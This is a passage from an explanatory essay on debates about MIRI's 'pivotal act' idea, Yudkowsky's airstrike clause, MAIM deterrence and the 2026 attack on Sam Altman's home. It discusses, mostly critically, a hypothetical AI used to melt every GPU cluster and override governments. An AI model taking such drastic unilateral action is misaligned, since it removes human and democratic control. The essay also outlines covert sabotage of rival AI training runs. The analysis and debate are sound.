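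Some people thought MIRI would have used the power if it had won the race. One commenter reasoned that Yudkowsky considers the US government incompetent and the AI companies reckless, so he would have been unlikely to hand the AI to either. Habryka expected Yudkowsky would instead have made public commitments in advance about what the system could be used for, and pointed out that his current campaign for a halt gives him no power. Neither can prove what MIRI would have done, because MIRI never came close to building such a system.

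A defender of MIRI compared it to a blacksmith who makes a sword, for the usual price, for a stranger who wants to kill the king and seize the realm. The blacksmith has helped somebody else seek power but hasn't sought any. This is a reasonable defense of the blacksmith's character, but it wouldn't reassure the king. Most people hearing about a pivotal act for the first time are in the king's position. They want to know whether some group will be able to override their government, and they care less whether that group works at MIRI.

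### Ngo on power and motives

Richard Ngo, who had discussed melting the GPUs with Yudkowsky in 2021, was working at OpenAI when he wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). In it, he argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. He didn't mean that its members are selfish or making a mistake. His examples are raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, giving jobs and grants to people who share the same worries, keeping research secret, and recruiting students.

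He thought the AI safety community did this more than most other advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members judge actions mostly by their results, and power helps with almost any result. They feel that the matter is urgent and that nobody else will act in time. And they concentrate on reaching elites. Outsiders, he argued, defend themselves against anyone who seems to be gathering power, and usually ignore the stated reasons. He thought this was sensible, because people who want power for its own sake also give good reasons. As examples of backlash he listed criticism of billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism, questions about whose values AIs will have, and the rise of accelerationists who favor open-source AI.

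Ngo's essay doesn't mention pivotal acts, but he applied the argument to them in the discussion below it. MIRI had claimed that it would use its power rightly, by performing a pivotal act, rather than wrongly, by replacing governments. Ngo thought this distinction made almost no difference to how outsiders would react. In MIRI's case, though, he thought the power was "too weird to trigger many defense mechanisms", and that people had mostly reacted by suspecting a cult. This fits the magazine coverage, which raised the cult question but didn't mention pivotal acts.

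Ngo's comparison with other movements is shakier. One commenter thought it rested on impressions, and later noted that environmentalists have political parties in 90 countries and spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023. The commenter's figure for AI safety was about $2 million, from a hostile Politico report. Ngo answered that he had written "most other" groups, not all of them. Interstice thought the size of the ambition mattered more than the budget, and compared MIRI to an environmental group that wanted to release a microbe to make oil production impossible, and settled for lobbying when it couldn't make the microbe.

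Other readers objected that OpenAI was itself trying to acquire more power than any company in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop it. Ngo had added a note about his employer. He thought the public already expected companies to seek power and distrusted them partly for that reason. That is a fair answer about public opinion, but the company is probably still the greater concern.

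Ngo didn't show that a fear of concentrated power caused the backlash he listed. Accelerationists who want open models may just dislike rules that would cost them money or limit their access. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* scored it zero for usefulness, arguing that in the United States any issue that becomes prominent also becomes polarized, however cooperatively its advocates behave. Pivotal acts in particular can't explain much of the hostility, since few people outside the forums knew about them.

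Ngo's practical advice, which bears more directly on pivotal acts, was that people should give up the idea that it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who needs a plan that is certain to be sufficient will want to control everyone who could spoil it, and will see any resistance as a reason for more control. Ngo wanted people to make contributions that would work if the rest of the world cooperated. The pivotal act was meant for a world that doesn't cooperate, so Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about how much cooperation to expect as well as about manners.

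### The surveillance charge

MIRI itself now warns about concentrated power. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have enormous power, a concern he considered separate from extinction. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's current position, says nobody should build a superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. This meets half of Dai's standard, since it requires scientific consensus but not public support.

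A ban answers the charge of domination by a private group, but someone would have to enforce it. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Vivek Haldar thought people had overlooked this problem in their alarm over airstrikes. He argued that enforcers would need to see into every data center and require tamper-proof GPUs that report forbidden work to the authorities. Because people can also train an AI on ordinary processors, enforcers would have to police all computation, which would mean the end of encryption. They would also have to monitor industry and electricity use to find hidden chip factories. Haldar called the result an "all-seeing police state" and expected it to go on to suppress other technologies.

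Haldar's first steps are close to what Yudkowsky asked for in TIME and in the later book, but the step from GPUs to all computation is much weaker. Ordinary processors are so much slower at AI training that a dangerous run on them would need an enormous number of machines, with the buildings and power supply to match. Inspectors could look for those without reading anyone's messages.

Haldar has a point about where the policy could lead. Yudkowsky's cap on computing power would keep falling, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and his TIME article set no lower limit. If researchers learned to train a dangerous AI on a few home computers, governments would have to choose between giving up the ban and monitoring people's homes.

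OpenAI has proposed a milder kind of inspection. *Governance of superintelligence* called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy AI. The authority would focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could build models below a certain level of ability without such regulation. Haldar could reply that powerful agencies don't always respect their limits, but his objection would then apply to a leading AI company as well as to the "doomer cabal" he was attacking.

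Haldar wrote that individual liberty never came up in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's podcast interviews. Yudkowsky may well have neglected it, but Bostrom's 2019 work on policing dangerous technologies would have been a better target for the surveillance charge than anything about GPUs.

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen attacked the proposals mainly for their violence, rather than as a plan to take over the world. He described believers in AI risk as wanting anything from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war, and complained that their precautions might cause a great many deaths. He treated the airstrikes as a more extreme measure than the ban, whereas Yudkowsky proposed them as a way to enforce it. Andreessen's worries about concentrated power were chiefly that large AI companies would use safety rules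 to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source rivals, and that China would use AI to control its people.

### What arms control can and can't answer

Defenders of the treaty usually answer that arms control already works by inspection and the threat of force. Haldar gave them an example when he praised the control of nuclear weapons as a case in which the world successfully dealt with a danger to its existence. That system includes international inspectors, export controls and, against Iraq's reactor, an airstrike. It hasn't turned the countries that accept inspections into police states.

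His other example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for safe experiments with recombinant DNA. Haldar admired them for managing without government regulators. But the next year, the US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into guidelines for the research it funded. The scientists at Asilomar also agreed there was a danger and were willing to slow down, while the treaty is meant for developers who don't agree.

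The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program after signing it. Nuclear material is also easier to control than chips, because few businesses need enriched uranium, while many need computers. The comparison shows that a treaty can have inspectors and penalties without a world police state, but not that this treaty would catch every cheat. The more certain its supporters want to be of catching cheats, the closer their proposal comes to the state Haldar described.

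Nobody in these debates seems to have noticed that the GPU example would require more surveillance than the treaty. Machines that melt every large GPU cluster would have to find them all, then keep searching the whole planet for new ones. Treaty inspectors need permission to enter a building and work for an agency that governments pay for, while only the people who ran the AI would control the machines.

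Haldar came close to describing this when he warned of a body "outside democratic and judicial guardrails". That phrase fits the owners of a GPU-melting AI better than an agency that governments set up by treaty, so he aimed the charge of domination at the wrong proposal. Ngo also treated the two together, but deliberately. He said that MIRI now promotes policies that "strongly centralize power", and he didn't need to separate a government from a private company to predict how outsiders would react. Habryka, defending MIRI, also blurred the two by counting an international ban as a pivotal act. Taylor objected that MIRI had thought a pivotal act required an AGI. The critics' confusion is understandable if MIRI's defenders also use one name for both.

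Even so, part of the domination charge applies to the treaty. Governments that join can bargain over its terms, and their voters can replace them, but countries that stay out have no such say. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A country could leave Yudkowsky's treaty too, but if it then built a large data center, the remaining members would be ready to bomb the data center.

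## What did policymakers do with these ideas?

Officials in Washington heard about Yudkowsky's TIME article within a day, but they mostly heard his prediction that everyone will die, not his proposals for a treaty and airstrikes. The idea that states might attack one another's data centers reached security specialists two years later, through other writers who had different reasons for it.

### The question at the White House

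On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published the article, a reporter brought it up at the daily White House briefing (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*, named the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News.

Doocy started with the open letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the letter's concerns. The Blueprint, which the White House had released the previous October, sets out principles for protecting safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She said a "comprehensive process" was under way and that she had nothing to announce.

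Doocy then quoted "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She referred again to the process and added, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are." The expert, Yudkowsky, had refused to sign the letter, but she answered as if he had signed it.

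Doocy asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. He never mentioned the treaty, the airstrikes or the risk of nuclear war. Jean-Pierre thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. She would have found it much harder to laugh off a question about whether Biden was willing to bomb a Chinese data center. The next reporter asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, and called this "a little more serious topic".

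On a forum where many readers shared Yudkowsky's fears, one person compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. Another thought events were going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed. Both reactions are reasonable, since the press secretary had no answer on extinction, but a fringe argument had reached the White House in a day. The exchange is poor evidence of what officials thought of the airstrike clause because nobody asked them about it.

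### Politicians and the fear of extinction

Some politicians gave the argument more attention. Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast in 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted to the European Parliament a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, had organized the statement, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the extreme possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely, but told people not to lose sleep over it for now.

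These politicians could talk about extinction because the statement didn't commit them to anything. It didn't mention a ban or say who would enforce one. Yudkowsky had paired the same warning with a call for an enforced ban, which officials could avoid discussing when they repeated the warning.

Attitudes in Washington changed under the Trump administration. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In August, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was attacking the prediction that one company's AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading companies' models had similar abilities.

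Sacks's point matters for pivotal acts, although neither man was answering the airstrike clause. A developer can stop everyone else only if it has a long enough lead, and if Sacks is right, no company has one. This makes a pivotal act look less feasible, but the danger that the act was meant to address remains. Yudkowsky had always expected several developers to reach dangerous AI within a couple of years of one another.

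Vance took the prospect of a pause more seriously in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the United States could stop if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would keep going and dominate Americans through its AI. Yudkowsky had written the airstrike clause for this situation. No country gains by building a forbidden data center if every country knows the others will destroy it. Vance's worry is therefore as much a reason to want enforcement as to reject a pause, although he would still need to persuade China to join.

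Members of Congress were more openly anxious by 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a news report on a congressional website, describes a meeting soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Anthropic was limiting access to selected customers because the model seemed able to get past ordinary cybersecurity and hack banks and government agencies. This worried many of the lawmakers. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, said he recognized that AI "is not going anywhere" before asking the panel about its dangers. Another Republican, Eric Burlison, compared what he had seen of one company's technology to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Lawmakers' constituents might want both protection from AI and the jobs it brings, which would make a worldwide shutdown hard for lawmakers to support.

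Senator Bernie Sanders went further in December 2025, when he called for a moratorium on building data centers for AI, a proposal he pursued in 2026. He argued that a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up and help ensure that the benefits didn't go only to the richest people. Yudkowsky wants to shut down existing large GPU clusters in every country because he thinks they will lead to everyone's death. Sanders's moratorium would stop only new construction in the United States, and someone could support it without believing that AI will kill anybody. It could end once Congress had passed good laws, while Yudkowsky would keep his shutdown in place until researchers had solved alignment, which might take decades.

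### The parts that governments adopted

Several governments have adopted policies that look like items on Yudkowsky's 2023 list, usually for other reasons.

| What Yudkowsky asked for in TIME | Nearest policy or proposal | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Track every GPU sold | American export controls on advanced chips, from October 2022; Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill to make exported chips able to verify their location | The aim is to keep the chips out of China, so that the United States stays ahead |
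| Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI | Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) | Companies had to report such runs and could then carry on; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Shut down the large GPU clusters | Sanders's moratorium | It would cover new data centers and only those in the United States |
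| Make immediate multinational agreements | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which 28 countries signed, including the United States and China | It recognizes possible catastrophic harm but contains no ban and no penalties |
| Be willing to destroy a rogue data center | No announced counterpart | |

It is hard to credit Yudkowsky with the restrictions on chips, because American officials had imposed the first broad controls about six months before his article appeared. They said the controls were meant to limit China's military and its surveillance of its own people. Later bills extended the same policy. An adviser or a member of Congress may well have read him, but the resemblance between his call to "track all GPUs sold" and a chip that reports its location doesn't show that they did.

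Tracking chips to win an arms race also conflicts with tracking them to support a treaty. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that anyone who talks of an arms race is a fool, and he wanted the United States to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. A government that tracks chips to win the race collects information a treaty would need, but it also gives China a reason to distrust any treaty that government later proposes.

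Some advisers wanted to speed up. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI before China. Advocates of a pivotal act also wanted a responsible builder to get there first, but only so that it could end the race. The commission proposed no way to end the race and did not say what China would do in the meantime.

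### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tried to answer that question in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that China would not passively accept an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and had led a national commission on AI and security. Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

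*Superintelligence Strategy* considers the position of a country that is behind in AI. If China learned that the United States was close to building a superintelligence, it would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the Americans had solved alignment. If the Americans lost control of the system, it might kill people in China along with everyone else. If they kept control, the United States might become so powerful that China could no longer defend itself. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

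The attacks could escalate as follows:

1. **Espionage.** A state uses spies, hackers and satellites to find out what its rival is building. Big data centers are hard to hide.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the model, its training data or the factories that make the chips, or hackers quietly damage the training run so that the finished AI disappoints its builders.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The state disables the data center or the power plants that supply it, and doesn't much care who finds out.
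4. **Physical attack.** The state bombs the data center or its power supply.
5. **Wider conflict.** If all this fails, it threatens other things that its rival values.

Covert sabotage has a well-known precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that made Iranian uranium centrifuges break down around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran didn't go to war over it, and its engineers at first had trouble telling whether they were under attack. That ambiguity helps keep a conflict small, but it weakens deterrence, because a government that thinks its engineers made a mistake will just start the training run again.

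Hendrycks and his coauthors think some version of this standoff will arise by default, so they want governments to make it safer. They recommend that each side explain beforehand which projects it would attack and how it might escalate, and that countries build large data centers far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. They add that inspectors could help show that a data center is doing ordinary work. Besides deterrence, they want to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists and rogue states, and to use AI to strengthen America's economy and armed forces.

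The paper deals with rival governments, but its argument is also one of the stronger objections to a pivotal act. A builder who hoped to align an AI and then use it to melt everyone else's GPUs would be making the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to stop. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a pact with Singapore like the one Yudkowsky imagined would not protect the builders, because China or the United States would attack the project before the AI was ready. A rival would have little reason to trust a promise that the AI would only destroy GPUs. The builders could try to work in secret, but they would then lose any legitimacy a government could have given them.

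MAIM wouldn't be a pivotal act, because each attack only delays one project. The targeted country can buy more chips and try again, so the threat of attack has to last indefinitely.

### What specialists made of it

Policy researchers mostly discussed whether MAIM would work. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) restated it as three claims leading to two conclusions and examined the grounds for each claim. He wrote plainly about cyberattacks on foreign data centers and "even kinetic strikes" (physical attacks) on computing and energy infrastructure, treating them as a forecast of what states might do. Vice's writer had reacted to a similar idea with disbelief in 2023.

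In nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it has to act before the superintelligence exists, based on a guess about what its rival's project will become. If it acts too early, it attacks a harmless data center and may start a war for nothing. If it waits for proof, the AI may already be finished and copied elsewhere. A laboratory could also find a way to train AI with much less computing power, making the giant, visible data center unnecessary.

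Hendrycks had not settled exactly what would set off an attack. When Kevin Frazier, the host of a Lawfare podcast, suggested that an AI with superhuman skill at hacking or creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered, "Well, it would depend. It would depend." He is probably right to be cautious, since many governments would like an AI that is very good at hacking, and attacking each one would mean constant conflict. But a threat deters people only if they know roughly what would trigger it. Yudkowsky's trigger, any large GPU cluster outside the agreement, is cruder and easier to state in advance.

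It is also unclear how the victim would respond. MAIM works only if a country accepts the loss of a data center or, better, expects the attack and never starts the project. If the country strikes back, the result could be the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Vice's writer had raised this objection to the airstrike clause, and it is stronger against MAIM because Yudkowsky hoped to have the United States and China on the same side, while MAIM assumes that they are opponents and that each is prepared to attack the other.

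Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They repeated that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable nations would probably threaten sabotage. Their title compares deterrence with the alternatives, which is the best way to defend the idea. A critic who shows that MAIM is dangerous still has to say what a frightened government would do without it. Steven Byrnes had similarly defended MIRI's old plan as a bad plan with worse alternatives. The defense works better for MAIM because governments already spy on one another and sabotage one another's weapons programs.

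But the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, presented the paper as more than a forecast, announcing that it "is not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". The fund's director, Varun Krovi, called the recommendations the "boldest, smartest, and most implementable" approach to national security in the age of AI. He meant the whole strategy, including protecting chips and competing with China, and he didn't call for strikes. But he was asking policymakers to act on a strategy that puts deterrence first, and a government can't deter anyone with an attack it isn't prepared to carry out.

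### MAIM beside the airstrike clause

| | Airstrike clause (2023) | MAIM (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | States that have joined a treaty, together | Any state capable of it, usually alone |
| What provokes the attack | A country outside the treaty builds a GPU cluster | A rival makes a bid for dominance through AI |
| Steps before bombing | None in the text; in 2026 Yudkowsky added "if diplomacy failed" | Espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattacks |
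| Legal basis | A treaty, though the target hasn't signed it | None beyond a claim of self-defense |
| AI development by the attacker | Forbidden as well | Continues |
| Risk of nuclear war | The allies accept it openly | The authors hope that clear threats and safer sites will reduce it |
| Tone | A plea, with orders to governments | Analysis, with recommendations |
| Authors | The co-founder of a small research institute | The director of a safety nonprofit, a former head of Google and the head of an AI company |
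| First readers | The general public, through a newsmagazine | Specialists in security and AI policy |

The less respectable proposal has a slightly stronger legal case. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Yudkowsky had conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories, so his alliance's treaty would give it no right to bomb an outsider. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak, which he cited as a precedent.

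The alliance would have a way around this that MAIM lacks. The Security Council can impose obligations on every country and authorize force, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto its decisions. Yudkowsky didn't propose using the Council, but if all five joined the treaty and none objected, it could act against a rogue data center. Under MAIM, the most likely target is China or the United States, and either would veto a resolution against itself. A state that carried out a MAIM strike would have to call it self-defense against an attack that had not begun.

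One defender of the TIME article made a looser comparison on the forum in 2023. He wrote that if a country refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly made such weapons, the members would probably respond with diplomacy, then economic sanctions, and perhaps eventually force. This is a sensible guess about how governments would behave, and it resembles the steps in MAIM, but Yudkowsky hadn't written down the intermediate steps, so his readers had to supply them. Another reader took "rogue" to mean a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Somebody pointed out that unless the group was on a ship in international waters, its data center would be on some country's territory, and bombing it would still be an attack on that country.

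### Why MAIM caused less of an outcry

Dave Kasten, who works on policy in Washington, was puzzled that people who worry about AI avoided the subject of force. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, he praised the paper for explicitly including conventional missile strikes on data centers. He wrote that national security officials had long said they might answer a cyberattack by blowing things up, yet people in AI policy seemed to have ruled out such responses without noticing. He stressed that any day American troops go into combat is a bad day. But in his field, he wrote, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then say the military could never be used against it.

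Another participant attributed the silence to opponents' mockery of Yudkowsky on Twitter, which had convinced people in AI policy that they would be mocked too. Some had told this participant that Yudkowsky had done "one of the worst things that anyone has ever done for AI policy" by mentioning force. The participant thought the damage was real but that people had misunderstood its cause.

A third participant noticed a weakness in Kasten's comparison. American officials talk about answering a cyberattack that has already happened, while Yudkowsky wanted to strike before anyone came to harm. The same objection applies to MAIM. This participant thought Yudkowsky's proposal wasn't very different from the paper's series of escalating steps, but that Yudkowsky had done little to help a skeptical official take it seriously. He hadn't explained how countries would reach an agreement, track the chips,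 detect cheating or make up for the lost benefits of AI. Yudkowsky had mentioned tracking chips and the need for agreements, but only in a sentence each. The participant also doubted his near certainty of doom, and thought the strategy would look very different to someone who put the risk at 20% or even 50%.

Framing probably explains much of the difference among security specialists. Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote about rivals, threats and stability, which these readers discuss every day. They didn't have to convince anybody that AI will kill everyone. An official who thinks extinction is nonsense can still believe that China would sabotage an American project it feared.

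It explains less about everyone else. Far fewer people read a long strategy paper than read TIME or the headlines about Yudkowsky's article, and people can't be outraged by a proposal they haven't heard of. The article also repelled ordinary readers less reliably than its critics assumed. One forum member sent it to four thoughtful friends with no connection to AI or effective altruism. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favor slowing down drastically. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends of one person are a tiny sample, but their reactions suggest that the tone bothered people more than the idea of caution did.

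Reputation must have helped too. Few people would suspect a former head of Google of hating technology when he writes about bombing data centers. Readers who knew Yudkowsky mainly for predicting doom could attribute his talk of airstrikes to his personality. It also mattered that many more people were worried about AI by 2025.

The most important difference may be how much each proposal would restrict the AI industry. Yudkowsky wanted to end large training runs everywhere, so accelerationists had a reason to attack him even if nobody ever dropped a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let companies keep building and selling AI, and wanted the United States to compete harder. Their threats apply only to a project that tries to dominate everyone else, so the paper gave investors little reason to fear for their businesses unless a rival government decided that one of their companies was such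 a project.

The violence itself does not seem to explain the 2023 outcry over the TIME article. The MAIM paper drew less outcry, although it describes two nuclear powers threatening to sabotage and bomb each other with no treaty between them. The paper's small audience explains part of the difference, but the specialists who read it argued about detection and escalation, while critics of the TIME article had often discussed only the bombing.

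### The strikes of March 2026

In March 2026, during a war in the Middle East, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that provide ordinary cloud computing to businesses and governments. The attacks were part of the war and had nothing to do with stopping a superintelligence, so they don't confirm the prediction that states will sabotage AI projects they fear. They fit Yudkowsky's proposal even less, because no treaty against AI existed.

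The strikes do bear on how easily someone could carry out either proposal. A state without a powerful air force hit commercial data centers in two other countries, so a large, stationary building full of chips is not a hard target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had recommended putting such buildings in remote places, but companies often want them near their customers. Stopping a particular AI would be harder, because attackers would have to know which building it was in and whether its owners kept a copy elsewhere.

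## What did the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home do to the debate?

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate, security guards put the fire out, and nobody was hurt. For three years, people who accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence had argued about what one of his readers might do. After the attack, they could point to a suspect who, according to the authorities, had written about "our impending extinction". Some critics argued that the attack followed logically from a belief in impending extinction, regardless of what Yudkowsky had written about treaties.

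### The case against the suspect

Less than an hour after the fire, authorities say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026), he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, is a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb who attended a community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria.

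Police found him carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say he used it to argue against AI, call for the killing of AI executives and investors, ask others to join him, and admit trying to kill one chief executive. The federal complaint doesn't name Altman or OpenAI, but both confirmed they were the targets, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

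The man accused of the attack faces both state and federal charges. California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm, and carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

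The prosecution and defense disagree about what the accused man meant to do. In Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". The accused man's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it a property crime at most. According to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), Ward accused prosecutors of turning vandalism into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. Jenkins answered that she would have acted the same way for any resident of the city.

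In April Ward also said he had been in a mental health crisis, and his parents said he had only recently begun to have such problems. In July she told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that point. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. As of July, no court had tested either side's account.

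Police also wondered whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and police hadn't identified her.

### What officials and Altman said

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that violence could not become the normal way to express disagreement about politics or technology. Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack planned and targeted. Neither blamed the groups that warn about AI.

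U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said in the press release that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted the promise without the condition, though perhaps from a different statement he made that day. Readers of the airstrike clause had dropped a condition in much the same way in 2023.

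Altman published a photo of his husband and their toddler, which he hoped would dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to calm their rhetoric. He suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him, published earlier that week, may have contributed to the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

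### The suspect on PauseAI's server

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that Moreno-Gama had already told journalists interviewing him for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race".

He had also joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said he had joined about two years earlier, had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but somebody had flagged one as "ambiguous". Discord banned him after the attack for "off-platform behavior".

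The replies he got there are harder to establish. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member, said in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, that nobody had agreed with the messages. In another episode, he recalled the suspect writing something like "I might take matters into my own hands" and everybody telling him clearly that PauseAI doesn't do that. Shapira admitted he didn't remember the exact words, and he had an interest in defending the group. A forum commenter had heard that Stop AI, another protest group, had also rejected the suspect's interest in violence, but this is hearsay.

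PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. PauseAI said "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for", and Stop AI denied any involvement and said it "seeks to protect human life". Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place" in the conversation about AI.

The suspect's belief in extinction from AI is well documented, but its source is not. Neither the federal press release nor the two Associated Press reports mention Yudkowsky, his airstrike clause or melting GPUs. The suspect may have read Yudkowsky, as many people in these circles have, but he could also have heard about extinction from the heads of AI companies, who have publicly warned of it for years.

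### The argument that doomers must favor violence

Some commentators thought it didn't matter what he had read. On this view, anyone who honestly expects AI to kill everybody has to approve of violence, and those who say otherwise are either insincere or confused. The newsletter Dossier made the case soon after the attack, in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

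1. Doomers think there is a real chance that AI will end the human species.
2. Most of them are utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, and for a utilitarian a larger harm justifies a more extreme response.
3. They prefer petitions and laws, but these may fail while the companies keep building.
4. If these do fail, nothing in the doomers' beliefs forbids violence, so their ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action".

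Dossier's writer accepts that the disavowals seem sincere, but thinks they won't be convincing until doomers explain what they would do if democracy proved too slow. In 2023, Torres warned of lone attackers for a similar reason, but started from the value of a vast future. The newer argument is simpler because it relies only on the deaths of people alive today.

Many people think there is a real chance of extinction but aren't doomers in any ordinary sense. Altman signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk that Dossier's writer cites against the movement. If the writer's argument held, Altman would be committed to attacking his own company.

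Not everyone who fears extinction is a utilitarian. Many people think murder is wrong even when it would save lives, and they still think so when the number of lives is larger. The effective altruists the writer has in mind do tend to care a great deal about results, but they could still accept firm rules against killing. Brennan had made a related point about rationalists, who mostly try to stop before a repugnant conclusion but have trouble saying exactly where.

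The biggest gap in the argument is that the size of a disaster shows how much people should be willing to give up to prevent it, but not which actions would prevent it. Even a strict utilitarian would need some reason to think that firebombing an executive makes extinction less likely, and Dossier's writer doesn't offer one. He writes that the movement has "a structural incentive to commit political violence", but his own article is evidence against such an incentive, since he uses the attack to discredit everybody who warns of extinction.

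A more modest version of the argument still holds. A strict utilitarian who believed that a murder would prevent extinction would have no principled reason not to commit it. It is therefore fair to ask people who worry about AI risk whether they object to violence because it's wrong or only because they think it wouldn't work.

### Yudkowsky's case that private violence cannot work

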